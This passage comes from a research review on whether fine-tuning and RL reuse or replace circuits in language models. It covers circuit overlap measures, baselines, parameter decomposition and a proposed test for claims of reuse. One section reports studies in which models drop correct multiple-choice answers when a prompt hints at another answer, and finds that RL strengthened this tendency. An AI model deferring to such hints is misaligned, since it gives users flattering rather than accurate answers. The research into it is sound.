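Fine-tuning also strengthened an old circuit in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, where Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2-small on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom for between 1 and 100 passes through the data. The margin by which the model scored the right name above the wrong one rose from about 3.5 before fine-tuning to 26.8 after 100 passes.

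The circuit grew from 1.92 per cent of the model after one pass to 2.68 per cent after 100, but the added heads performed the same functions as the old ones. Their share of the circuit's margin also fell, from about 19 per cent (1.2 of 6.2) after one pass to less than 2 per cent (0.4 of 26.7) after 100.

GPT-2-small has backup heads that copy the right name if researchers disable the heads that normally do so. After three passes, one of these backup heads was copying the name even with no heads disabled, and its direct contribution to the margin had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. Chhabra and colleagues count this as strengthening, which is reasonable because the head could already copy the name. But researchers who compared only lists of heads would have missed the change.

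Wang and colleagues got a different result on tasks that the base models did poorly. The tasks were five kinds of mathematical problem, including addition and subtraction, number sequences and least common multiples. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 16–40 per cent to 79–100 per cent. They followed the circuits through training, mainly in Pythia-1.4B, and repeated the analysis of addition and subtraction in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. At each checkpoint they used EAP-IG and kept the top 5 per cent of connections. They then counted the components and connections that had entered or left the circuit since the previous checkpoint, as a share of the number in the original circuit. By this measure, connections changed two to three times as much as components.

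The changed connections seem to indicate where the model learns. When Wang and colleagues gave extra LoRA rank to the five layers with the most changed connections, accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 reached 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent when they gave the same extra rank to five random layers. This is evidence that the changes aren't just noise, but a layer can be important for learning whether its connections are new or old.

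### Why the studies disagree

The choice of task probably explains part of the disagreement. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2-small chose the right name about 98 per cent of the time, and Llama-7B tracked entities with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Both models therefore had a working circuit to strengthen. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that gets most sums wrong has less to build on. Its circuit is also harder to interpret, because faithfulness measures whether a circuit agrees with the model, not whether its answers are right. The comparison may therefore partly be between a circuit that produces mistakes and one that produces correct sums.

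How much a circuit appears to change also depends on whether researchers compare components or connections. When researchers build a circuit by selecting connections, a component usually stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. If each component has five connections in the circuit and fine-tuning replaces a random 30 per cent of all connections, the chance that a component loses all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. So we should expect components to change less than connections even if fine-tuning rewires the circuit at random.

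The cut-off can also make a slight change look like a new connection, because a connection that moves from just outside the top 5 per cent to just inside it counts as new and pushes another one out. The entity-tracking results can suggest either reuse or change, depending on the criterion. The old heads recover most of Goat-7B's accuracy, which suggests reuse, but at least 103 of the 175 heads (59 per cent) that the new search found in Goat were not in the old circuit.

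To interpret such changes, we need to know how much circuits differ without fine-tuning. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides a comparison for anchoring, where a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. Base and instruction-tuned models shared 64 to 66 per cent of their top connections, while the circuits for low and high anchors within a single model shared 66 to 71 per cent. Instruction tuning therefore changed the circuit only slightly more than switching from a low anchor to a high one.

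A second baseline uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for different versions of the same task in the same model had average indices of 0.30 to 0.66. Two circuits of equal size that share 65 per cent of their connections have an index of about 0.48, which is within that range. The tasks and models differ, so this is only a rough guide, but a large change in a circuit's connections isn't enough to establish a new mechanism.

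Finding the same components before and after fine-tuning is no more conclusive. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. Using whole heads and MLP layers as the units and EAP-IG as the search method, they found that circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points. A component that survives fine-tuning may therefore be one the model needs for almost every task. Prakash and colleagues compared their circuit with random heads, which recovered almost no accuracy, but comparing it with a circuit for an unrelated task would be a harder test.

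Li and Subramani found the opposite pattern for individual neurons, whose circuits were much more specific to a task but varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Neurons that appeared for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for any one prompt, compared with 89 per cent for whole components. Because of this variation, a study of neurons could easily find "new" circuits even without any training.

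### What happens to circuits during RL

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed one mechanism through several stages of post-training. The models they studied abandoned a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt included a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to what they were without the hint reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switched answers. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent.

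Gupta and colleagues then tested whether post-training had built this behaviour into those heads. They copied the base model's query and output weights for the heads into the post-trained model, and it gave in to hints about as often as before. Most base models also followed hints in plain text, and seemed to resist them in chat format mainly because they rarely answered correctly there in the first place. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without hints, the Llama-3.1-8B base model gave in at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples.

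The final RL stage made models more responsive to hints in 12 of 13 tests. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues studied Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B before and after RL. They swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the two versions of each model, so that each version attended to the words the other would have, but otherwise used its own weights. This moved each version 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's response to hints. In the base models, stronger attention to the hint in these layers also generally increased the response, so it is plausible that RL strengthened an existing pathway.

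The location is less certain than the overall result. In Tulu, some random sets of layers had as large an effect as the chosen ones, apparently because they included a layer with an important head from the circuit. When a second round of controls excluded this layer, all 20 random sets for each model moved less than 30 per cent of the difference.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared RL with SFT in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using science questions. The starting model's circuit contained 297 heads. The RL model's circuit included about 68 per cent of them, and the SFT model's included 52 per cent. The RL model also forgot less, although its outputs had moved further from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence. The researchers suggest that preserved circuits may explain the difference in forgetting.

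But the circuits are so large that much of this overlap could be due to chance. The SFT circuit contains 46 per cent of the model's heads, so a random set of that size would include about 46 per cent of the old circuit. For RL, the chance level is about 51 per cent. The SFT result is only about 6 points above chance, and the RL result about 17.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started RL from the SFT model. At least 16 per cent of the old heads (nearly 50) must therefore have been missing from the circuit after SFT and present again after RL. The researchers suggest that RL restored these heads. An unstable search could produce the same pattern, and repeating the search on one unchanged model would help distinguish these explanations.

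Models trained with RL may also rely on additional components to combine skills in new ways. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to choose the next step in formal proofs. They looked for "bridge" components, which belong to the circuit for a proof that combines rules but not to the circuits for the separate rules. Bridges made up 34 and 16 per cent of the circuit in the two settings where RL improved combined proofs the most, and at most 5 per cent in the other settings.

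Disabling the bridges in one RL model lowered accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99 per cent, so the bridges matter for combining rules. But Sheng and Fu defined bridges by comparing tasks within a model, so these components may have served the same function before RL.

A single round of training can also reuse one circuit and replace another. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* studies models that were first trained to write one word after another and then to fill in masked words in any order. For one pair of models, the circuits for the Anna-and-Tom task had a Jaccard index of only 0.193, but the few connections they shared were essential. Disabling these cut accuracy to 28.1 per cent, while disabling an equal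 number of other connections left it at 92.4 per cent. On another task, the index for the same pair was 0.008. An update has only one sparsity and one norm, so we cannot use either to determine which tasks kept their old circuits.

### Circuits and weight statistics in the same models

Few circuit studies report weight statistics, but some compare training methods that restrict the update in different ways. Prakash and colleagues studied two models trained on the same arithmetic data, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B without it. The old circuit recovered 89 per cent of accuracy in Goat and 88 per cent in FLoat, and the new circuits were equally large. In this case, restricting the rank made almost no difference to how much of the old circuit the model reused.

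Wang and colleagues likewise found that LoRA and full fine-tuning changed connections in similar ways. The circuits changed less with IA3, which trained even fewer parameters than their LoRA runs. They attribute this to the smaller number of parameters, so training very few parameters may limit how much circuits change.

The size of an update can also show that training barely changed a model. Gupta and colleagues found that RL didn't affect how a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model responds to hints. But the released RL update was 45 times smaller than the one for the 8-billion-parameter model, so they concluded that the result is weak evidence about RL at that scale. This is a sensible use of a weight statistic.

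*Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the updates of two RL models are nearly perpendicular in almost every layer, and infers that RL strengthens "different orthogonal circuit shortcuts for the same task". But perpendicular updates don't imply different circuits. Suppose an output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the two inputs always have the same value. If one run raises w₁ by 0.1 and another raises w₂ by 0.1, the updates are perpendicular, but both models compute the same thing from the same information. Two random updates to a large matrix would also be nearly perpendicular. We would need to examine the circuits themselves to know whether they differ.

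### What circuit comparisons can miss

Several different circuits may reproduce the same behaviour. Li and Subramani applied two search methods to the same tasks in the same models, and the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. If a study used one method before fine-tuning and another after, the circuits could therefore differ more because of the change in method than because of training.

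Even the rule for breaking ties can change how much two circuits appear to overlap. Sheng and Fu compared the top ten heads in an ordinary model with the top ten in a model that had most of its weights fixed at zero. The Jaccard index was 0.67 when they broke ties by the heads' order in the model and 0.03 when they broke them at random. They recommend that researchers report the search method, cut-off, tie-breaking rule and random baseline with any claim about shared circuits.

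Circuits of different sizes can also produce the same behaviour. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models to perform a task with fewer connections. Before this training, the circuits were on average 7.4 times as large as they were afterwards. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning also roughly halved circuit size. A smaller circuit after fine-tuning may therefore mean the model has concentrated an old computation in fewer places.

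Working with features instead of heads avoids some of these problems but adds others. Feature dictionaries can create false differences, as described earlier, and can miss a real one if the new feature is too rare or too weak to be included. Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that circuits made of features also fail to be both consistent across prompts and specific to a task.

### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

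Parameter decomposition is meant to find mechanisms in a network's weights without assuming that single weights, neurons or heads are the right units. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that this method splits a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. Training favours simple components and the use of only a few of them for any one input.

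The earlier rank-two update shows why the last condition helps. We could write that update either as two separate links (French to formality, legal questions to caution) or as two mixtures of them. A French text about cooking needs only the first link, but it would need both mixtures, so preferring fewer active pieces picks out the separate links. This preference doesn't depend on the coordinates, because if we rotate the residual stream, the pieces rotate with it and have the same effects.

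Later methods make the search more practical. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses rank-one pieces and learns how much each one matters for a given input. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also allows more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns. This matters because models can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, and singular vectors can't separate such features.

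Researchers have moved from small transformers to a model with 8 billion parameters. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed Qwen-3-8B and used the pieces to recover mechanisms behind the known circuit for the Anna-and-Tom task. Many different decompositions could fit the same weights, so they tied each piece to the features it reads or writes. Errors in the features can therefore carry over to the pieces.

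Researchers could test whether fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms by decomposing the base and fine-tuned models and matching their pieces. A matched piece that only became stronger would support reuse, and a piece of the fine-tuned model with no match in the base model would be a candidate for a new mechanism. Researchers would also have to decompose the base model more than once to see how many pieces fail to match even without fine-tuning.

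### Testing a claim of reuse

To test the claim "RL changed 20 per cent of the weights, so it reused old circuits", we have to name a behaviour and a unit. A testable version might be that RL improved a model's mathematics by strengthening connections that the base model already used for mathematics. We could test this in five steps.

1. Check the precision. Compare the float32 master weights, or retrain in float32, and count a weight as unchanged only if it is identical. Existing work has done this step for RL, through the comparison by Hu and colleagues and the retraining by Shenfeld and colleagues described earlier, and it removes most of the force of the 20 per cent figure.

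2. Compare the update with noise and with matched training that lacks the content of interest. For RL, this could mean random updates of the same size, and a run with the same prompts and settings but shuffled rewards. If the run with shuffled rewards also changes about 20 per cent of the weights, that number can't tell us how the model learned mathematics. Altaf ran similar controls for SFT and DPO in small models, but this step is still missing for RL.

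3. Measure the change in function. Researchers should test the new skill, older skills and any rare prompts on which they suspect a change, as well as the KL divergence from the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues have done this for RL on broad sets of tasks. Zhu and colleagues also tracked the divergence throughout their runs with some weights frozen. This step shows how much there is to explain, but not which mechanism explains it.

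4. Test whether the base model's components are enough. Run the old circuit alone in the RL model, and compare it with random circuits and with circuits for other tasks. This test uses the RL model's weights, so the old heads could pass it while doing a new job. Researchers should therefore also check each head's role, copy the base model's weights into the circuit, and swap activations in both directions. Prakash and colleagues did much of this for SFT. For RL the step is partly done, since Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns before and after RL, but they copied base weights only to compare base models with post-trained ones.

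5. Look for features that the base model lacks. A candidate has to be absent from the base model's activations, not just from its dictionary, and changing it should affect the new behaviour. Two dictionaries trained on the base model would show how many false candidates to expect. Minder and colleagues searched for new features in a chat model, and Ward and colleagues traced one old feature in a reasoning model. Neither study settles whether RL adds features, so this step remains largely undone.

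The claim of reuse would be well supported for that behaviour if the old circuit accounts for nearly all of the improvement, base weights work in its place, and step 5 finds nothing. If the old circuit falls short, researchers should disable the additional components to see whether the improvement depends on them. Those components might be copies of old heads, as in GPT-2-small, or they might do something the base model couldn't.

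The best current evidence on RL supports a narrower claim than the original one. Gupta and colleagues found that, in two models, RL strengthened an existing response to hints, largely by changing attention patterns in the middle layers. They found this without counting changed weights, and the stronger response is a side effect of RL rather than a skill it was meant to teach.
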